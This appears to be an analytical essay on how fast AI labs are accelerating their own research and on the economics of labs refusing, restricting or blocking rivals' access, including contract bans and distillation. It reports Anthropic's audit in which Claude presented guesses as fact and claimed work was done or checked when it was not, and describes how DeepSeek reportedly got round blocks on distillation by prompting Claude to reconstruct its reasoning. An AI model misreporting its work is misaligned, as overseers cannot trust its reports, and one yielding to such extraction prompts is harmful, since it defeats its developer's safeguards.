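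Asking people is easier, but they tend to exaggerate. In a METR survey of May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and made them 3 times as fast. METR gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if that estimate were right, the whole lab would speed up that much only if its experiments sped up too.

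Output figures raise a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models, and all of them implied that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. Kwa (2026) assumed that code was still as good and concise per line as before 2025, and noted that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

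Other tests give an AI a research problem to work on without human help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one built on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 in labour for each 1 percent improvement. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run in computing and operating costs, starting from an already highly tuned record. In the July 2026 results, GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while two older models made no real progress. Before the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 was released in September, METR found that it did markedly better than Fable 5 on a cheaper version of the contest, but thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument.

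### Anthropic's pace

Whether a lead grows depends on the speed of the whole lab. Anthropic tracks this speed because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for the most dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI.

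Anthropic found neither in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, gives three reasons for ruling out a doubling. Mythos 5 was above the long-run trend on the company's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but by about as much as the previous frontier model, so capability was rising at a roughly constant rate. Unpublished internal measures showed no sustained doubling. Progress on automated research tasks was also on trend, although models now do so well on these tasks that a good score can't rule out a dramatic acceleration.

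Anthropic also checked 886 everyday uses of the model for mistakes that a competent employee would avoid. In 41, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case it declared a software release healthy after looking for a single type of error, then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. A model like this needs supervision, which limits how much research a lab can hand over to it, but it can still save its supervisor a lot of time.

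In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion with less confidence. It reported "early signs of potential acceleration" and warned that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to measure a very recent speed-up. It also interpreted the index as showing a single jump in April 2026, followed by progress at the earlier rate, rather than an accelerating trend. The data could hardly settle the matter, because Mythos 5.1 scored 162 against 159 for Mythos 5, and the 95 percent confidence interval around its score was 11 points wide.

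For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index, the growth rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which on a simple reading means that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

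Some of the difference from the June card reflects timing. Anthropic's published estimates had already risen to at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The rest of the rise came from adding models Anthropic had kept for internal use. Both make it harder to argue that the rise was a one-off jump.

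Part of the difference, however, is in how Anthropic described its evidence. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

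The estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is less certain than its repetition suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own further doubts that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot assess it.

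Anthropic's speed-up does not show that it is pulling away from its rivals, because METR compared the company with its own past. The only public comparison with the field is in the same assessment, where the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 might mean that Anthropic is now moving faster than its rivals. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also suggested that tests may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured speed-up is not real.

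### OpenAI's pace

OpenAI has accelerated too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the pretraining loss of the company's base models, measured by how well each one predicts OpenAI's own code. The loss (lower is better) fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce a run of groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki thinks a similar run in pretraining research could conceivably come "as soon as 2027".

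In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown. But the sevenfold figure is high largely because the loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because OpenAI's gains in between came mostly from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

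Even if the sevenfold acceleration is real, AI did not necessarily cause it. OpenAI attributes the steep part of the curve mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI did meaningful design work on its newest models. Comparing OpenAI's curve with Anthropic's would not show which lab is ahead, because labs train on different data and test on different text. The record does show that Anthropic was not the only lab to speed up in 2026.

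### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over this work. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the November edition, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so the forecast does not independently confirm the measurements. OpenAI has a later target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can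 make progress on deep learning, according to The Indian Express.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes, measured by how long a person would need. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark predicted. His data are weak evidence about Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, so Naam and METR could both be right if AI speeds up the measurable parts of research and leaves the messy parts to people.

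None of these forecasts predicts how far apart the labs will be, but if progress speeds up, the leader could end up with far more capable systems than its nearest rival even if its lead in months stays the same. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the old pace. If it becomes ten times as fast, the same lead is worth two and a half years.

### Why followers have kept up

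The lead of closed models has not grown yet. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind them at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in late 2026. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, 64 days brings about as much progress as 128 days did at the old pace, so the gap in capability has stayed about the same. If it moves only 1.4 times as fast, the gap has shrunk. In either case, followers must have sped up too. But Raschka counts only public models, and Anthropic's internal ones are further ahead.

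The top-ranked model also keeps changing. In November 2025 xAI's Grok 4.1 took the top score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and Google's Gemini 3 beat it within a day, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026). This suggests that no lab has yet had a feedback loop strong enough to protect its lead. It is only weak evidence against feedback loops existing at all, since labs that each had one could still overtake each other.

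The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without leaving one lab in front. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, not to automated research. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched it four months later, and its published method helped the whole field speed up.

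Small labs can still find methods of their own. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for around $0.5 million. Magic then spent about $4 million on a model that beat every public open base model at predicting text. These results show how much a follower can save on pretraining, but they compare Magic's models with open ones and leave out the later stages of training, which produced much of the recent progress.

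Secrecy could slow the spread of ideas. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's assessment partly by the risk of helping rivals. Sam McCandlish wrote that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He evidently expects rivals could use the information quickly. If labs publish less and keep their best models to themselves for longer, the next doubling may not spread as the last one did.

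The followers' record also comes from a period when they could buy access to the leaders' public models. ChinaTalk estimates that copying of every kind roughly halves the Chinese labs' lag, though paid access accounts for only part of that effect. Nobody has observed a follower that had lost this access, and Anthropic's limit on Fable 5 would have brought that situation closer.

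## Why a lab might refuse to serve its rivals

A lab that sells its model to a competitor makes money but also helps the competitor catch up. Whether it should sell depends on which effect is larger and on how much of the same help the competitor could get elsewhere.

### The sell-or-refuse calculation

Let *m* be the margin on a rival's custom, meaning what the rival pays minus the cost of serving it. Access raises the rival's chance of overtaking the lab by Δ*p*, and *V* is what staying ahead is worth to the lab. If nobody else offers comparable help, the sale costs the lab Δ*p*·*V* on average. If the rival can get a share *s* of the help elsewhere, refusing avoids only the rest of that cost, so refusal pays when

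(1 − *s*)·Δ*p*·*V* > *m*

As an illustration, suppose the margin is $50 million, access raises the rival's chance by half a percentage point, and staying ahead is worth $20 billion. The help then costs the lab $100 million on average. If nobody else can provide it, refusing gives up $50 million to avoid a $100 million loss. If another lab's model would give the rival 80 percent of the same help, refusing still gives up $50 million but avoids only $20 million, so the lab does better to sell. The break-even point is *s* = 0.5, and it moves a long way when the other numbers change:

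| Margin *m* | Rise in the rival's chance Δ*p* | Value of staying ahead *V* | Refusal pays if *s* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 0.5 points | $20 billion | 0.50 |
| $14 million | 0.5 points | $20 billion | 0.86 |
| $50 million | 0.5 points | $200 billion | 0.95 |
| $50 million | 0.1 points | $20 billion | never pays |

Anthropic estimated in its original system card for Fable 5, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that its limits on frontier model development would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Its revenue run rate was just above $47 billion in May 2026, so if revenue follows traffic, those requests bring in about $14 million a year. Rival labs also buy much else, and a lab that sends flagged requests to a weaker model still earns some revenue from them.

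The $200 billion is about a fifth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that month (Peterson 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). In Peterson's main calculation, 74 percent of that value comes from cash flows more than ten years away. Anthropic would therefore lose far more if a rival overtook it for good than if one led for a few months. Leads have lasted only months so far, which is a reason to use a lower *V*.

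Nobody can measure Δ*p*. As in the two-lab example, access helps a start-up most, but it is too far behind to overtake Anthropic soon. OpenAI and Google could overtake Anthropic, but they have strong models of their own, so *s* is close to 1 for them. A lab gains most from refusing a close competitor that lacks one particular thing, such as a good coding agent.

A lab's best choice also depends on what the other labs do. If OpenAI and Google also refuse to serve a start-up, *s* falls and Anthropic's refusal becomes more effective. If they keep selling to it, Anthropic mostly just loses a customer to them.

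### Who was ahead when the restrictions came

As a lab's lead widens, other labs' models become poorer substitutes and *s* falls. A lab should therefore restrict rivals when it is clearly ahead and sell to them when it is one of several equals.

The record fits this only loosely. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt 2026), a post written by ChatGPT-6, dates Anthropic's cut-offs of the start-up Windsurf to June 2025 and of OpenAI to August 2025. Anthropic was not the overall leader that summer, since OpenAI's revenue was far larger, but it did lead in coding. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic shareholder, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had 42 percent of businesses' use of models for coding, twice OpenAI's share. Both cut-offs involved coding, as Windsurf sold a coding assistant and Anthropic objected to OpenAI's use of its coding tools.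 OpenAI left its own API open to Anthropic.

Anthropic's position was stronger when it limited Fable 5 in June 2026. Its revenue run rate in May was about twice the $2 billion a month that OpenAI had reported in March, though the two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently. At the launch, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. Anthropic had the top score on Artificial Analysis' index when it limited some of Fable 5.2's research abilities in November.

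All four restrictions came from Anthropic, so they are not enough to separate the effect of a lead from the effect of the company's own habits and beliefs. Licences for open-weight models offer a little more evidence. Alibaba restricts its largest Qwen model and lets people use a small one freely, as one would expect if smaller models have more substitutes. Meta moved to closed models without having taken the lead, which does not fit the prediction.

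### Raising a rival's costs

Economists have a standard explanation for why a firm would raise its competitors' costs instead of simply outselling them. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out and hopes to recover the money later. In a price war, a large firm loses more than its smaller rival. Raising a rival's costs can be cheap, and it works even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs immediately sells less. The dominant firm can then raise its price or take more of the market.

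The strategy pays if the price at which the dominant firm can sell its current output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose the firm has a share *σ* of the market, buyers cut their purchases by *ε* percent when the price rises 1 percent, and the smaller firms raise their output by *ε*ₛ percent. An increase in the smaller firms' marginal cost then raises the price by this fraction of the increase:

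1/(1 + *ε*/[(1 − *σ*)·*ε*ₛ])

If the dominant firm has 60% of the market, the elasticity of demand is 1 and the smaller firms' elasticity of supply is 2, a strategy that adds $9 to the smaller firms' cost of each extra unit raises the price by $4. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $4. If buyers would leave at the slightest price rise, the firm gains nothing.

Losing access to Claude makes a rival lab's next model more expensive to develop without raising the cost of serving its customers. Development is a fixed cost, and Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs. A higher fixed cost raises prices mainly by driving firms out. In the entry model described earlier, four firms break even when each has a fixed cost of 4. If one firm refuses to sell research help and this raises the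 other three's fixed costs to 5, one of them leaves. The remaining three then charge 2.5 above unit cost instead of 2, and the firm that refused earns a profit of 2.25 instead of zero.

### The Chicago reply

Lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago doubted that a firm would gain by refusing to sell competitors an input they need. Suppose a monopolist makes an input for $10, and consumers will pay $100 for the finished product. Finishing it costs the monopolist another $30, but costs a more efficient competitor only $20. If the monopolist finishes the product itself, it earns $100 − $30 − $10 = $60. If it sells the input to the competitor for $80, it earns $70, so refusing to sell would cost it $10 a unit.

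Posner (1979), in *The Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis*, concluded that a firm acting alone usually cannot gain or strengthen a monopoly unless it is "irrationally willing to trade profits for position". He assumed that each unit of the finished product requires a fixed amount of the input. Salop and Scheffman accepted this argument for a monopolist whose customers use the input that way, but thought few industries fit that description. *A Simple Model of Anticompetitive Vertical Integration* derives the Chicago result from three assumptions: a single supplier of the input, identical finished products, and public contracts that charge a fixed fee as well as a price per unit. The result fails if any of these assumptions does. Frontier AI fits none of them well, since several labs sell strong models, the products differ, and large customers negotiate in private.

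Refusing to supply a rival is less effective when the rival has other suppliers, but it can still raise the rival's costs. Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, modelled a supplier that also competes with its customers. When it stops selling to them, the remaining supplier faces less competition and charges them more. If Anthropic refused a start-up, OpenAI and Google could charge that start-up more. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, objected that such models need the refusing firm to stick to its decision even when it could win the customers back by undercutting the other supplier. They also showed that a refused customer may stop investing, or that another supplier may rescue it through a merger. Anthropic could then end up competing with the start-up as part of OpenAI or Google.

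The Chicago argument fails for a research tool in two more ways. First, a lab does not use research help in proportion to its sales. An idea that its engineers find with Claude in one week improves every answer its next model gives, so a price per token cannot capture the idea's value. Second, the seller cannot tell how much the help was worth, though in the illustration above it would have to charge the rival an extra $50 million to come out even.

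Even if the leader could price access perfectly, there might be no deal. In the Chicago example, selling makes the whole chain more profitable, and the monopolist takes the gain. In a race, helping the follower narrows the gap between two competitors, which pushes down prices for both. Suppose the leader would lose $20 billion by being overtaken and the follower would gain only $12 billion. If access raises the chance of that by half a percentage point, it costs the leader an expected $100 million but is worth only $60 million to the follower, so no price suits both. A deal is possible only if the follower would gain more than the leader would lose, perhaps because it reaches customers the leader cannot.

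Refusing to supply a rival can also be rational when it lowers profit now but raises it later, as Fumagalli and Motta (2018) showed in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure*. In their model, a firm sells both an input and the finished product. It faces a more efficient competitor in the finished product now, and may face one in the input later. Suppose the firm earns 10 when one of these competitors is in the market, 8 when neither is and 3 when both are. If it supplies the first competitor, it earns 10 now and 3 later, or 13 in all. If it refuses, and the first competitor cannot survive without the input, it earns 8 now and 10 later, when it buys from the new input supplier on good terms, or 18 in all. Even if the refusal also keeps that supplier out, the total is 16.

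In the model, the competitor enters one market first. A rival lab can use Claude to build a direct substitute for Claude, so the threat to Anthropic's business is more immediate than in the model. Refusal also may not keep out an entrant that plans to supply both markets itself, as OpenAI and Google already do.

### A model of AI companies

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, applies foreclosure theory to AI companies that sell a model and also an application built on it. Anthropic sells Claude to coding tools such as Cursor and competes with them through Claude Code. In Besanson's model, the seller can give rivals slower answers or fewer features without cutting them off. Doing so pays when

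*α*·*M*·*u*·[(1 − *u*) + *r*] > *P*·*ρ*·*η*/*q*

The left side is what the seller gains when consumers move to its own application, where *α* is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, *M* is the seller's margin on its own application, *u* is that application's market share, and *r* is each rival's share. The right side is the API revenue the seller risks, where *P* is the API price, *ρ* is the chance that a rival stays, *η* is how sharply that chance falls when service gets worse, and *q* is the quality of service.

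Besanson gives Claude Code 54 percent of the market for AI programming tools. With *α* = 0.7, *M* = 0.4 and each rival holding 5 percent, the left side is about 0.077. With Besanson's baseline values for the API terms and *q* = 1, the right side is about 0.038, so giving rivals worse service is profitable. If rivals were twice as ready to leave, the right side would be 0.075 and almost all of the gain would disappear. Rivals' readiness to leave plays the same role here as *s* does in the simpler calculation.

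Besanson estimates that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to favour their own applications. By the same estimates, Anthropic has almost no such incentive in its consumer business and more in coding, where it made its 2025 cut-offs. But Besanson set many of the values by judgement and included only one supplier. He also found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic was giving Claude Code better service.

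Besanson also argues that a seller that withholds its best model altogether keeps its advantage for as long as it does so. In practice, the advantage lasts only until another lab releases an equally good model.

### What refusing costs

A lab loses more by refusing a rival's business when it has computing power to spare. When chips are short, it can sell the same capacity to another customer and lose almost nothing, but when chips sit idle, it loses nearly the whole payment because it has to pay for most of them anyway. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic cannot cancel about 80 percent of its infrastructure obligations or owes them regardless of usage. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts. If growth slows, turning away paying labs will look much less attractive.

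Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected commercial pressure to make labs sell their capabilities. They argued that companies spending so much on research must sell products, and that no developer can hold back a capability while competitors sell theirs. One researcher at a frontier lab saw "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, since labs know so little about other fields. That is a good reason to sell to banks and drug companies but a weaker reason to sell to competing labs, because AI research is the field the seller knows best. Several interviewees also doubted that a lab could keep an advantage by withholding a capability, since knowledge spreads between labs.

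A refusal can also alarm customers whom the lab never meant to refuse. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, reported that Anthropic aimed its limits at Chinese labs but that the fiercest backlash came from Western researchers. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, the episode hurt a company that had presented itself as friendlier to researchers than OpenAI. A small loss of trust would outweigh the gain from refusing a rival. In the illustration, refusing a rival that had no alternative left the lab $50 million better off. If the lab keeps half of each dollar of sales, it would lose that gain if its other sales fell by $100 million, about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's run rate in May 2026.

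Anthropic's revenue shows no such loss and kept growing quickly through October. But Anthropic made the limits visible within days of the launch, so this growth doesn't show how customers would have reacted if it had kept them hidden.

Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier ready. Windsurf's users lost direct access to Claude partly because OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and other start-ups that rely on one model could lose access too. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that a developer has more trouble keeping a business customer that can transfer its experience to another model. A refusal can prompt start-ups to prepare to switch, which raises *s* and makes later refusals less effective.

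Some of the customers a lab turns away will choose open-weight models, as Hugging Face did during the cyberattack, but customers more often choose them for their price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that some American companies have moved work to Chinese models to save money, although it concludes that Kimi K3 had no clear cost advantage over competing frontier models after accounting for speed and token use. There is little evidence yet that restrictions have shifted much demand to open-weight models. If they did, the extra customers would help pay for the models that do most to make future refusals less effective.

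### Whether a lab owes rivals its tools

A lab may think it is entitled to refuse to serve its rivals. François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, thinks companies have no obligation to build tools that help their competitors. This view has force because developing a model costs a lab billions of dollars, and hardly anyone expects companies in other industries to do research for their competitors.

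A lab's right not to help competitors applies more easily to choosing what to build than to restricting what it already sells. By Hetzscholdt's account, Anthropic deliberately limited how much Fable 5.2 improved at some kinds of frontier research during training, which is close to declining to build the tool. With the first version of Fable 5, Anthropic had already built the ability and sold the model to the public, then planned to make it work less well for certain requests without telling customers. A right not to help competitors does not obviously include a right to charge them for help that has been secretly weakened. Labs also build on one another's work, as Anthropic does with Google's transformer design. That doesn't oblige Anthropic to sell Claude to Google, but it makes the comparison with ordinary trade secrets less exact.

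## Contract bans, account cut-offs and blocks on distillation

Labs wrote bans on competitors into their contracts years before Anthropic limited Fable 5. Contracts do little to stop customers who lie about their identity, so labs have also closed accounts, refused to serve whole countries and hidden part of their models' output.

### What the terms forbid

A non-compete clause bars customers from using a model to build competing products or models. All three leading labs have one. The table below compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which bind businesses and API customers, with Anthropic's consumer terms, OpenAI's *Business terms* and *Education terms*, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. The Microsoft and Meta rows come from *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), which compares the clauses of eight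 AI developers.

| Terms | What the customer may not do |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, business | Build a competing product or service, including by training competing models |
| Anthropic, consumer | Develop competing products or services, "including" training any AI or machine-learning model |
| OpenAI, business | Use output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions |
| OpenAI, education | Use output to develop competing models, or extract output automatically |
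| Google, Gemini API | Develop competing models, or extract or copy any component of the service |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Create, train or improve any other AI service |
| Meta, Llama 2, 2023 | Improve any other large language model |
| Meta, Llama 3.1, 2024 | No such ban, but a model built from Llama must have a name that starts with "Llama" |

OpenAI's and Google's terms restrict only the development of competing models, so a company may use GPT to build a rival chat app or coding tool. OpenAI's rule covers GPT's output, including code, so a lab breaks it by having GPT write training scripts for a rival model as well as by training one on GPT's answers. Anthropic's business terms are broader and cover any competing product. Read literally, they would bar Cursor, an Anthropic customer whose coding tool competes with Claude Code. In practice, the wording lets Anthropic decide which competitors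 to object to.

All of these bans depend on what the customer builds, so universities get no special treatment. An academic can study Claude's mistakes and publish the results, but if she trains a model on Claude's answers, she has to judge whether it "competes", and the clauses give no threshold of size or quality. Anthropic's business terms have no exception for research, though Anthropic can give permission. Its consumer terms could mean that only competing models are forbidden, or that every machine-learning model counts as a competitor, including a student's spam filter.

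OpenAI makes exceptions for certain types of model. Its *Business terms* (2023) let customers use output to develop models that mainly categorise, classify or organise data. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) forbade customers to develop any machine-learning models, but Google has since narrowed the ban.

### Whether a court would enforce them

A lab can act on these clauses without going to court. Anthropic may suspend a business customer that it "reasonably believes" is breaking the ban. It promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Customers must also help Anthropic verify their identities and what they use Claude for.

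Winning in court would be much harder, according to Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They argue first that the law gives copyright to human authors, so a lab probably has none in the text its model produces. Anthropic also assigns whatever rights it has in that text to the customer. The weights may be too functional for copyright as well. A licence is permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, and the lab may own nothing that would let it forbid copying.

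That leaves contract law, which is uncertain for another reason. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, so some courts refuse to enforce contracts against copying material that copyright law leaves people free to copy. Other courts disagree. Even an enforceable contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts Claude's answers online and a rival that never accepted Anthropic's terms trains on them, those terms don't bind the rival. Henderson and Lemley add that a court might strike down a ban on competition under antitrust law or the doctrine of copyright misuse, and they consider such bans "noxious as a matter of public policy".

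At the end of 2024, no model developer was known to have sought damages or an injunction under these terms. Developers had only suspended accounts. Anthropic's contract suggests one reason. It limits each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous twelve months and excludes lost profits, so a rival that spent $1 million on Claude in that period and used it to build a competing model would seem to owe Anthropic at most $1 million for breaking the contract. Disputes go to binding arbitration, although either side can ask a court for an injunction. If Anthropic pursued a rival through arbitration, the public might not learn how the arbitrator read the clause.

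The argument about third parties is weaker when a company opened accounts under false names, because it did agree to the terms and lied to get access. A fraud claim might also escape the liability cap, but a judgment against a company in China would be hard to collect.

### Cut-offs

OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. According to Tobin, in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*, Chinese programmers "shrugged" and used open models instead, mostly Meta's at the time. These models were good enough that the block hardly hindered them.

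In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude while OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the start-up. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of less than five days' notice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, Google hired Mohan, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left of Windsurf, which got Claude back. Since access returned with the change of owner, Anthropic's reluctance to supply a competitor probably mattered more than its shortage of computing power.

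When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own API access that August, it said that OpenAI's use of Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5 broke the ban on building a competing service. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard practice in the industry. Anthropic then said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The two companies disagreed mainly about where evaluation ends and building a competing service begins. A lab that measures Claude's coding ability to see what GPT-5 lacks is doing both, and Hetzscholdt notes that a start-up has to guess where its supplier will draw the line.

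A month later, in September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a country it does not serve. It had never sold Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also said they could use Claude to advance their own AI development and compete with American firms. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's run rate was then around $5 billion, which makes this a much larger sacrifice than the Fable 5 limits.

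Anthropic next built a barrier into the model itself, launching Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flag attempts at distillation and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. Three months later, US agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 anyway.

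### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in 2015. A large "teacher" model predicts each next word by giving every possible word a probability, and a smaller "student" learns to match all of those probabilities. If *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for word *w* and *q*(*w*) the student's, training lowers

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the teacher gives "reduces" 60 percent, "lowers" 30 percent and "raises" 10 percent. The student learns all three numbers from a single example.

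A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word the model produced. If that word was "reduces", a student model trained on the output can only be trained to make "reduces" more likely, and it needs many more examples to learn that "lowers" would also work. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert therefore prefers the name "synthetic data" for what labs do now.

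The copier first chooses a skill, such as fixing bugs, and writes thousands of prompts that exercise it. It sends them to the model it is copying and discards the bad answers, which it finds by running the code against tests or having another model score them. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers word by word. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review, carried by NDTV, of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small public case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, built 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

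The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers during reinforcement learning, and those grades determine the rewards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Other copiers have the teacher write the training tasks.

Reasoning text is more useful than answers alone for copying a model. A student model trained only on the answer to a mathematics problem, such as 204, has one number to predict and may memorise it. If the training data also includes 600 words of working, the student learns to predict each step, including where the teacher model corrects a mistake and starts again. It can then apply the same methods to new problems.

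### Defences and their side effects

Labs hide their models' reasoning, or show only a summary, to make distillation harder. OpenAI did this with o1 in September 2024 and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Customers pay for the hidden reasoning but cannot use it to check how the model reached its answer.

Copiers look for ways around blocks on distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished and write it out step by step. The result is a plausible reconstruction that may differ from the model's actual reasoning, but it can still serve as training data. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert suspects that labs can't fully stop this. He guesses that reasoning models are so inclined to write out their reasoning that a complete fix would make them much less capable.

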